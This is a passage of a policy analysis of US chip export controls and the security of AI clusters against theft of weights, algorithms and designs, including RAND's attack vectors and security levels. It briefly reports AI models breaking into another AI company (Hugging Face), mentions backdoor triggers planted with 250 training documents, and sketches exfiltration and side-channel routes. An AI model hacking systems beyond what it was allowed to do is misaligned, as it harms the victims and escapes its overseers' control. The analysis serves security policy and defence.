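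A cluster of 760 H100s is very small for training a frontier model. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, the chips would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model. They could, however, run a stolen model. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 760 of them have about 60 terabytes, enough to hold several copies of a model whose weights take up a few terabytes. A thief who rented just under the threshold could study the model and use it for a hacking campaign, but could not serve millions of users.

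An operator can't escape the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. The control also applies if the use of the chips changes later. For example, a data center in Thailand that buys chips for local customers and then rents a significant number of them to a Chinese company needs a license for the new use. Operators that already served such customers before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

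BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used in online stores and social media feeds, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat. It has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

The rule generally doesn't cover renting out chips in Virginia to Chinese companies, because that involves no export, reexport or transfer abroad. But chips in a domestic data center might count toward the rule's threshold if the owner links it to a foreign one. Suppose a company runs sites in Virginia and Malaysia as a single system, and its Chinese customers use 500 H100s in each. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it. If BIS counts the Virginia chips, the company would need a license to send more chips to Malaysia, though it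 could avoid this by separating the two systems.

BIS has restricted foreign data centers but left Chinese companies able to rent directly from American ones, which gives them a reason to switch. Tan warned before the rule came out that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to consider this. A rule meant to deny China computing power could therefore bring more Chinese customers into domestic clusters. Most of them would presumably want only to train models. But a customer with an account is already past some of the defenses that keep outsiders away, and a hostile one could look for weaknesses in the isolation between tenants. On the other hand, the operator would know more about such a tenant than about an anonymous intruder, and American agencies could watch it more easily than if it rented in Indonesia.

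For this to work, the operator has to know who its customers are. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records of them, and report to the Commerce Department when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Because the proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks rather than on export law, it could cover data centers in the United States. BIS never adopted a final version.

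That proposal addressed domestic security more directly than section 744.24 does. Hackers rent American servers partly because traffic from them looks less suspicious to American targets, and an identity check makes renting harder. A foreign intelligence service could still get around the check by setting up a shell company, paying someone to open an account or stealing a legitimate customer's password. The check would mainly have stopped careless attackers and given investigators a record to follow after an attack.

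The January 2026 rule on H200s applies a similar idea to data centers in China. The exporter must obtain a description of how its customer screens remote users, and give BIS a list of intended cloud users from eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Chinese cloud companies that buy the chips must also exclude military users, and they need BIS's approval to transfer weights trained on the chips to users not named in the license application. BIS therefore puts conditions on some weights trained in China, although in November it removed its general control on the most advanced American weights.

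The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to both rental routes by treating remote access to computing power much like an export. BIS could then require cloud companies, including those in the United States, to check that their customers were unrestricted or licensed, and could penalize those that didn't. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, and by May 2026 the House had passed a revised version. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

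The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules under it. Tan describes several difficulties in writing them. A customer can divide a large training run among several data centers, hide behind shell companies or disguise its location. BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on physical chips, so most of the checking would fall to cloud companies. If they had to distinguish a dangerous training run from ordinary business use, they might have to look more closely at their customers' work, which providers generally say they don't monitor, partly to protect privacy.

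There are also arguments for leaving the American route open. Chinese customers bring revenue to American companies, and their presence may show intelligence agencies what Chinese developers can do. Tan does not settle whether that insight is worth the security risk. The risk to the clusters themselves depends partly on how well operators separate tenants from one another. A known Chinese tenant may be a tolerable risk if that separation is strong. Customer checks do little to make up for weak separation, because a dangerous tenant may be registered as an American company.

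### Chips for American buyers first

A cluster also needs new chips to grow and to replace those that fail. The January 2026 rule is meant to protect the domestic supply when companies sell chips to China. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, falls within these limits, while the B200 exceeds them.

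An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify that there are enough of the chips in the United States. It may not fill a Chinese order if that would delay an American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the exports won't divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The capacity condition matters because Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for both the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips, which use closely related production processes. TSMC might otherwise use the wafers for China's H200s to make Blackwell chips for American customers.

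BIS has said it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It can check shipping records and delivery dates fairly easily, but it will find it harder to establish what a factory would have made without the Chinese order. TSMC and its customers plan production months ahead, and an exporter can often argue that it would not have used the capacity for American orders anyway.

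The rule also limits export volume. The total processing performance of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total that the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. For a single chip model, this is equivalent to counting units. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send up to 300,000 to China, which would give Chinese buyers a third of the combined 900,000.

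The limit is looser than it may appear, because it counts American shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. Chips that American companies bought in 2024 still raise the number that can be exported in 2026, even if those companies now want only newer models. The limit keeps China's purchases of each model below America's, but only the certification about delayed orders addresses whether an American buyer can get the chip it wants this month.

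Because an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they can go on to China. The U.S. government raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at around the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). If those tariffs apply to chips passing through, sales to China become more expensive. That may favor American buyers a little, although neither the tariff nor the test increases chip production.

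The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) would have gone further by giving American buyers a right of first refusal on advanced chips. Before exporting these chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that American buyers had had the chance to buy them first, and show that the sale would not add to a backlog of American orders. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

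Supporters of the bill argued that American start-ups and universities should not wait for chips while Chinese companies received them. Nvidia replied that it did not deprive American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. The disagreement is partly about facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as how long Nvidia's customers wait and why. Giving Americans first refusal of H200s also does little for a company waiting for Blackwell chips, unless the two chips compete for the same factory capacity.

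Even a perfect supply rule would not make a cluster harder to break into. An American company that received its chips three months earlier could install them in a badly guarded building, and neither the January rule nor the bill's priority for American buyers would have required better security. A reliable supply could still help a cluster recover from an attack. If an attacker destroyed 5,000 servers, priority over Chinese buyers might shorten the owner's wait for replacements. But the owner would also need working power equipment and cooling, and a chip export license does not speed up their delivery.

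## Theft of model weights, algorithms and designs

Export licensing leaves the security of a domestic cluster to its owner. A foreign intelligence service that gets past the owner's defenses could copy the model weights, learn the methods behind them or take the cluster's designs. AI companies and their suppliers have already lost code, designs and training data, and two developers' model weights have leaked. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a foreign state, so the evidence on that risk is mostly expert judgment.

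### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of that judgment comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. The study groups 38 "attack vectors", or methods that help a thief get closer to the weights, into nine categories.

Ordinary hacking accounts for four of the categories and 15 of the vectors. The attacker runs unauthorized code, abuses someone's credentials, weakens the system that controls access or finds a way around it. Physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors that range from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site. Five vectors work through people, for example by bribing an employee or getting a spy hired. Another five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The last six go through suppliers or target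 hard-to-reach data and networks, such as computers with no internet connection. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, though not necessarily against an AI company.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), and defines a security level that should stop each class.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level that should stop it |
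|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
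| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Protection against foreign states therefore begins at SL4. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It also cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A state could try seven times to steal such a model, succeed only on the last attempt, and still spend less than the model cost to train. The attempts may cost even less than this suggests, because a state can reuse its hacking tools on later targets.

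At SL3, a company has sharply reduced the number of people with access to the weights, and those people work through software that makes copying difficult. A thief must defeat two independent layers of security. At SL4 there are four layers, and the company builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware because it no longer relies on software alone for the most important protections. At SL5 there are eight layers, and the company keeps all weights, except copies in commercial use, on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

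The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about attack methods that few people outside intelligence agencies have seen in use. RAND scored each method's feasibility against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so the scores don't measure how exposed any particular AI developer is.

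### How secure the companies are

Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's defenses, so they have to judge them from insiders' accounts and from break-ins that become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) collects such accounts from insiders. It was written by two brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government. According to TIME, researchers told them that security at the leading laboratories had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights. One had been reported on the company's internal messaging system and remained unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

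Officials and data center operators also told the brothers about an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The published account doesn't identify the company, the attackers or the stolen property, and outsiders can't check it. Among the cases here, this is the only reported theft from an American AI data center itself.

On April 30, 2026, Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), described American AI companies as relative newcomers with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Their business also depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology, which makes that technology harder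 to close off.

The most concrete evidence came in September 2026, when researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a team of three. They reached OpenAI's internal code repository and then reported the flaws to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

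Three outsiders could enter an OpenAI code repository, far fewer people than the hundred in a standard state operation, so the repository was not at SL4 and probably not at SL3. OpenAI may guard its weights much better than its code, but many of a company's most valuable methods are in its code.

### Why algorithms are harder to guard than weights

Few employees need to read model weights directly, and a company can keep these enormous files on a few machines and monitor what leaves them. It can't confine the methods that produced the weights in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 framework, calls these methods "algorithmic insights". They include ways to design a model, prepare its training data, improve it after the main training run and run it cheaply.

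A recipe for training a model may be in the code, a design document, a slide presentation for executives and the heads of everyone who worked on it, so securing the code alone does not protect the recipe. Some of the most important ideas are also simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. One example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based.

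Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025, to list the ways a thief could obtain an insight. Their list has 44 vectors, most of them from the 2024 study. Six are specific to insights, including drawing an employee into conversation, watching a screen over someone's shoulder and exploiting people who have left the company. Surveillance that could at best help a weight thief find a password can be enough by itself to steal an idea.

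The experts worried most about human intelligence, the use of people as sources. An employee may give away a secret at a party or a conference without realizing the listener works for a foreign service. Several methods seemed feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the company's own mistakes, such as an exposed password. The company's AI tools add another risk, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal a restricted project to an employee on a different team.

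In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but they didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

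Secrets can also get out without a break-in. Lohn mentions that the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in spring 2026. Among other things, the leak exposed a routine that Anthropic used to spoil the results for rivals who tried to copy its product.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement halves three times in two years, falling to an eighth. If a developer two years behind stole all the algorithmic advances it lacked, it could in principle match the leader's results with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. Such a theft could make up for much of a country's chip shortage. The calculation probably exaggerates the gain, because researchers publish many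 of their advances and others discover them independently.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method can, however, be applied to every later model too. If a rival had learned how to train models on human feedback before researchers published the technique, it could have made each of its own models easier to use, but it would still have had to build a working chatbot itself.

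Export law adds very little protection here, because most training methods have no classification of their own.

### Breaking in over the network

A thief who comes over the network has to get in, find the weights and get them out. The first step may involve a machine far from the cluster. RAND describes how attackers got into the password company LastPass through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. In the 2009 campaign Operation Aurora, Chinese hackers used targeted phishing messages to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies.

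Weights are harder to extract because of their size. IAPS lists the cluster's main network, its separate management network and covert channels as possible routes. A thief can avoid this difficulty by stealing a copy stored somewhere less protected. The two leaks that RAND cites happened in roughly this way, and neither required an attack on a cluster. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had given copies to outside researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance, and blamed an employee of one of its early customers.

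*Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), testimony to the same commission on the same day, distinguishes two kinds of Chinese hacking. Some groups try to remain undetected for years in networks that may become useful later. Others, including private contractors, work fast and accept that investigators will identify them. Some of these contractors hacked on their own initiative and sold what they found to several Chinese state customers. Joseph Lin, who heads a technology company, was describing attacks on government and infrastructure rather than on AI clusters, but both kinds of hacking could threaten a cluster. An undetected intruder could copy each new model as the company finished it, and a contractor might steal one without orders and look for a buyer afterward.

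The scale of China's program makes repeated attempts likely. Lin quotes a January 2024 statement by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, that even if all of the FBI's cyber staff worked only on China, Chinese hackers would outnumber them by at least 50 to one. A defense that stops almost every operation may still fail against repeated attempts. If, for example, each operation has a 5 percent chance of success and the chances are independent, a state that mounts 20 operations has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, of succeeding at least once.

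AI makes it easier for attackers to keep trying. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about 20 AI models, each with its own task, and used them against real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the models could try many of them. Companies usually rely on several imperfect layers of defense and hope that no attacker will find a hole in every one. Lohn argues that this approach fails against an AI that keeps probing and learns where the holes are. In April 2026, he considered the boost to China's hacking more hypothetical than real. That July, OpenAI's own models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, as Young (2026) reports in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*. The Hacktron break-in in September is evidence that AI can now help a small team break into a leading AI company. Neither incident involved a foreign state.

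Hackers can also steal secrets from AI companies' suppliers. According to *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, an AI safety newsletter, hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone could use some of this data to impersonate the experts Mercor hires. The theft was part of a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software. Google's threat analysts linked one of the largest of these attacks to North Korea, but the newsletter doesn't attribute the Mercor theft to that country.

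Against a network thief, export law offers at most an extra criminal charge after the files have gone abroad.

### Insiders and the Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI cluster secrets required no hacking. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarizes the trial evidence. From May 2022 to April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. He was then negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he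 downloaded the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software platform that let Google's data centers train large AI models, so Ding took plans for an AI cluster rather than a model. They said he also took blueprints for chips that Google was designing to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

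A limit on outgoing data that would catch someone copying model weights might miss files like Ding's because they are much smaller. Even at a megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte model.

The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of China.

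On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the jury's guilty verdicts on the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The jury had heard that Ding promoted China's AI policies to investors and applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's government, but Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

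The trade secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in total. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

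On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest significant sums in them. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a sanctions law that is separate from export controls. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

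The case is good evidence that an engineer at one of the world's most experienced technology companies could copy cluster designs for almost a year, but weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence. As the ruling stands, Ding was an entrepreneur who stole for his own business, and no court has found that a foreign service directed him. A service that trained and paid its source would presumably be less disorganized than Ding was. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and they worried about employees whose accounts or devices someone else has taken over as well as spies.

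All 14 counts against Ding concerned espionage or trade secrets, and none was an export offense. Even the rules on deemed exports don't stop engineers from copying files they need to open for their jobs.

### Signals that leak from hardware

A computer's power consumption, the time it takes to finish a task and the radio waves from its circuits all vary slightly with the data it is processing. Someone who records these signals can sometimes work out the data from them, a technique called a side-channel attack. Some attacks require a sensor near the machine, while others need only a program that runs on the same hardware and measures small delays.

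These channels tend to be slow. Suppose one carries 1,000 bits per second without errors. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits and would take about 500 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. A spy would therefore do better to look for the key to a stored, encrypted copy of the weights, and then steal the copy by another route. A short description of a training method could also leak this way.

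The experts disagreed more about side channels than about almost any other method in RAND's list. RAND still requires protection against the simplest attacks on electromagnetic leaks at SL4, and advanced measures against side channels at SL5. No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen an AI model's secrets through a side channel, but a successful attack might leave no trace in the victim's logs.

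Export law does not stop anyone from recording such signals. It applies only if someone recovers controlled technology from them and sends it abroad.

### Neighbors in shared buildings

In some data centers, a foreign company can get a sensor close to a server by renting the space next to it. Many data centers offer "colocation", in which several companies lease racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, say that more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide work this way, and that they hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model inches from the servers of a Chinese company, which must cooperate with China's intelligence services if they ask.

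Tenants are not supposed to be able to reach each other's racks, but workers constantly replace servers, and many of them are local contractors on short-term jobs. Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician who comes regularly could get past the doors, cameras and access logs to hide a listening device or swap in an altered part. Even a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, according to RAND.

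Sharing a building can also expose a company to digital attacks. Tenants have sometimes been able to see another tenant's data or interrupt its work because of flaws in the software that separates customers, in graphics chips, and in cooling or management systems.

Shah and Feldman think the danger is greater outside the United States, where oversight is weaker. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centers in Southeast Asia, and American companies are looking for space in the same markets. Almost none is vacant, so the American companies have little choice of building, and landlords rarely tell them who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman advise companies with advanced AI systems to find out who shares their building.

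These sources describe an opportunity for spies, but cite no case in which a neighboring tenant stole a model. If colocation accounts for a fifth of the world's computing capacity, most computing takes place elsewhere. A company that fills a whole site with its own cluster has no neighboring tenants, but it still has contractors. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that insiders with physical access could steal intellectual property or tamper with hardware. It cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. The survey measures concern and is weak evidence of how often such attacks occur.

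An American data center owner doesn't need an export license to lease a Chinese company a rack next to an AI cluster in Virginia. For data centers abroad, BIS could make separating tenants a condition of an export license, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for the most advanced models.

### What China would gain from stealing

All these routes take effort and carry some risk of exposure, so the threat depends partly on how much a foreign state wants what the clusters hold. Lohn told the commission that China's reasons to steal American AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing.

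The first reason to steal from AI companies is to get help with hacking. The best models can find software flaws that people have missed. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to selected partners, so a Chinese agency that wanted to test it would have had to steal it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which an intruder could use without taking the model. Theft could also help Chinese developers catch up and weaken their American competitors. Lin places such economic gains first among four aims of Chinese hacking. The others are intelligence on people and institutions, access to critical infrastructure before a conflict, and leverage in a crisis.

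Lohn also sees reasons why China might hold back from stealing models. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, while China wants its cheaper models to spread as widely as possible. When he testified, those models were about six months behind the leading American ones, which was good enough for many customers. Stealing a model already on sale might therefore save Chinese developers only a few months, though an unreleased American model would be worth more.

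The Chinese government may not trust a stolen model. It blocks American AI services at home, partly because it worries about the views that foreign developers build into them. Lohn cites American research in which as few as 250 training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. A Chinese agency that ran stolen weights would have to consider that risk, but it could avoid most of the risk by stealing training methods or cluster designs instead and using them to build its own system.

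## Whether denying chips to a rival weakens the threat or strengthens it

A Chinese agency that stole an American model would still need chips to run it. Chip denial, the policy of limiting how many advanced AI chips a rival can obtain, might therefore protect American clusters. It does nothing to keep a thief out, but it would make a stolen model less useful and leave the rival with weaker AI for hacking. However, a rival that can't get enough chips to train its own models also has a stronger reason to steal one. Most writers on chip denial ask whether it slows Chinese AI and say little about break-ins at American clusters, so their evidence bears on this question only indirectly.

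### How chip denial could protect a cluster

The argument that denying chips weakens the threat begins with China's shortage of them. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls computing power China's "binding constraint" and notes that Chinese founders complain more about export controls than about money or engineers. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited US officials' estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's best AI chip is roughly comparable to Nvidia's older H100, and China makes very little of the fast memory that these chips need.

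The shortage affects what Chinese companies can do with models they already have. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) quotes the developer Zhipu on "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference", where inference means answering users' requests with a finished model. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips there. According to Lawfare, a Chinese technology blogger blamed a lack of computing power and cash for DeepSeek's decision to make its V4 model text-only.

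A company in Zhipu's position that received stolen weights would have to take chips from its customers to run them. It would need more chips to adapt the stolen model or build a successor. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that China could steal internal models designed to automate AI research. Such a model would help China most if China had the chips to run the experiments the model proposed.

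Chip denial could also make break-ins less likely to succeed. A rival that can't train the best models has weaker tools for finding software flaws, and American defenders with better models can find and repair some of those flaws first.

Smuggling weakens these effects, but FDD argues that the controls can still work if some chips get through. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, often at a large markup and without updates. Training a large model takes thousands of matching chips that run together for weeks, and a black market can't reliably supply them.

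### What a thief could run with 10,000 chips

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one. Suppose a thief steals a model whose weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least 13 chips to hold them. The thief would probably use 16, because servers usually hold eight chips and the model needs working memory for the text it is processing. Sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 for working memory.

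At 16 chips per copy, a thief with 10,000 such chips could run 625 copies of the model. Each copy can serve many requests at once. If each served 50, an illustrative figure, the thief could have about 31,000 requests in progress at any moment. That is too few for a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT but enough to run a great many automated hacking agents.

Training the same model would be much harder. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. All 10,000 chips would need almost four months. Stealing the weights removes the need for a training cluster.

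The table applies the same calculation to larger and smaller supplies of chips. It rounds up to whole eight-chip servers and assumes that the owner uses every chip for the stolen model, which no real owner would do. The figures for ByteDance, Huawei and the H200s come from the House committee.

| Supply of chips | Memory per chip | Chips per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s, about the most a Chinese customer could rent below the November 2026 threshold | 80 GB | 16 | 47 |
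| 10,000 H100s | 80 GB | 16 | 625 |
| 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia | about 180 GB | 8 | 4,500 |
| 200,000 Huawei chips, the estimated maximum for 2025, if all were Ascend 910Cs | 128 GB | 16 | 12,500 |
| 400,000 H200s that could reach China under the January 2026 rule | 141 GB | 8 | 50,000 |

The enormous difference between the first and last rows matters if China wants to put a stolen model into every government office or sell it to the public, but much less if it wants to run a hacking campaign. The Chinese attacker in Lohn's testimony linked about 20 AI models, and a single copy of a stolen model serving 50 requests at once could do the work of all 20. The 16 chips needed to run that copy would fit in two servers. FDD's point about small, irregular batches is a good reason to doubt that smugglers can supply a training cluster, but one small batch is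 enough to run a stolen model.

The thief can also shrink the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the memory needed, usually with little loss of accuracy, so 10,000 H100s could run about 1,250 copies. The Cipher Brief describes how Chinese developers could also use a stolen model to train smaller ones that kept much of its ability. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each would fit on two H100s, so 10,000 could run 5,000 copies.

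Denying chips to a rival limits how widely it can use a stolen model, but the denial would have to be almost total to stop the rival from using the model at all.

### Why scarcity could make theft more attractive

A rival should be most tempted to steal a model's weights when it can run a leading model but can't easily build one as good. With no chips, it would have little use for the weights, and with as many chips as it wanted, it could train its own model. China seems to be in the middle position. If so, tighter controls could for a long time give it more reason to steal, before they eventually made stolen weights useless.

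Even a developer with plenty of chips might steal a model to save the cost of training one or to learn what a competitor is doing. Selling China more chips would remove only part of the motive to steal, and it would let China run more copies of any model it stole.

The House committee wants stricter controls, yet it gives one of the clearest arguments that controls encourage theft. It says that where US law limits Chinese companies' access to chips, tools and cloud services, they turn to "evasion, deception, and unauthorized access". It interprets the growing number of thefts as a sign that China is "increasingly desperate" and that deterrence is failing. In response, it proposes raising the penalties and closing the remaining gaps.

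Most of the cases behind that judgment involve smuggling. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Export controls create this kind of crime, since nobody would need to smuggle chips that were legal to sell. But a smuggler who deceives a supplier doesn't threaten a cluster in Virginia, and may even reduce the need to attack one by providing chips another way.

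The committee also cites the espionage verdicts against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but a judge has since thrown them out. And Ding began copying Google's files five months before the first controls on AI chips, so those controls can't explain why he started.

### Phishing at an AI company and at Taiwanese chip firms

Two reports by the security company Proofpoint connect Chinese hacking to American restrictions more directly. Both concern phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get a password or install malicious software.

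Proofpoint's *Artificial Sweetener* describes a May 2024 campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently linked to one leading American AI organization. The attackers used a free email account to send messages about an AI tool, with a compressed file attached. Anyone who opened the file and ran its contents installed a program that recorded keystrokes and let the attackers control the computer. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Earlier research had pointed to Chinese-speaking operators, but Proofpoint had no new evidence of the attackers' identity.

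Proofpoint noticed that the campaign coincided with a May 8 Reuters report about American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and said it was "possible" that such restrictions would lead Chinese hackers to target people who had the information. This is weak evidence that chip denial causes spying. The Reuters report was about access to AI technology, while the chip controls were already 19 months old. Proofpoint first saw the malicious file on the day the report appeared, so the attackers could hardly have prepared the campaign in response to it, although they might have heard about the plans earlier.

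A year later, Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* made a stronger connection. Between March and June 2025, Proofpoint saw three Chinese state-sponsored groups target Taiwan's chip industry. One posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruiters from hacked university accounts. Another pretended to represent an investment firm and approached analysts who specialized in Taiwanese chip companies. The third sent false security warnings that led to a fake login page. Proofpoint researcher Mark Kelly told The Hacker News (2025) that the groups had targeted about 15 to 20 organizations and that the company knew of no successful break-in.

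Proofpoint had previously seen only sporadic attacks on the industry. It judged that China's drive for self-reliance, "accelerated by external pressures from export controls", had likely made spying on chip companies a higher priority. But the drive predates the controls, since FDD dates China's main chip investment fund to 2014, five years before the American chip controls began to take shape. Kelly gave a more general explanation to Capacity, a telecommunications publication, saying that China's economic priorities consistently drive its cyberespionage.

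Some of the increase may also reflect what Proofpoint could see. It reports that many established Chinese groups had moved from phishing to other ways of breaking in, and that new groups had started phishing. Because Proofpoint monitors email, it would notice the new groups but might miss older ones that had attacked chip companies by other means.

*Tall Tales* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, reports activity that overlapped with Proofpoint's cases but had targets outside the chip industry. Citizen Lab thinks the group responsible probably only breaks into email accounts, perhaps as a contractor for the Chinese state. A contractor's targets depend on what its customers order, so the attacks on chip companies may be weak evidence of why the group exists.

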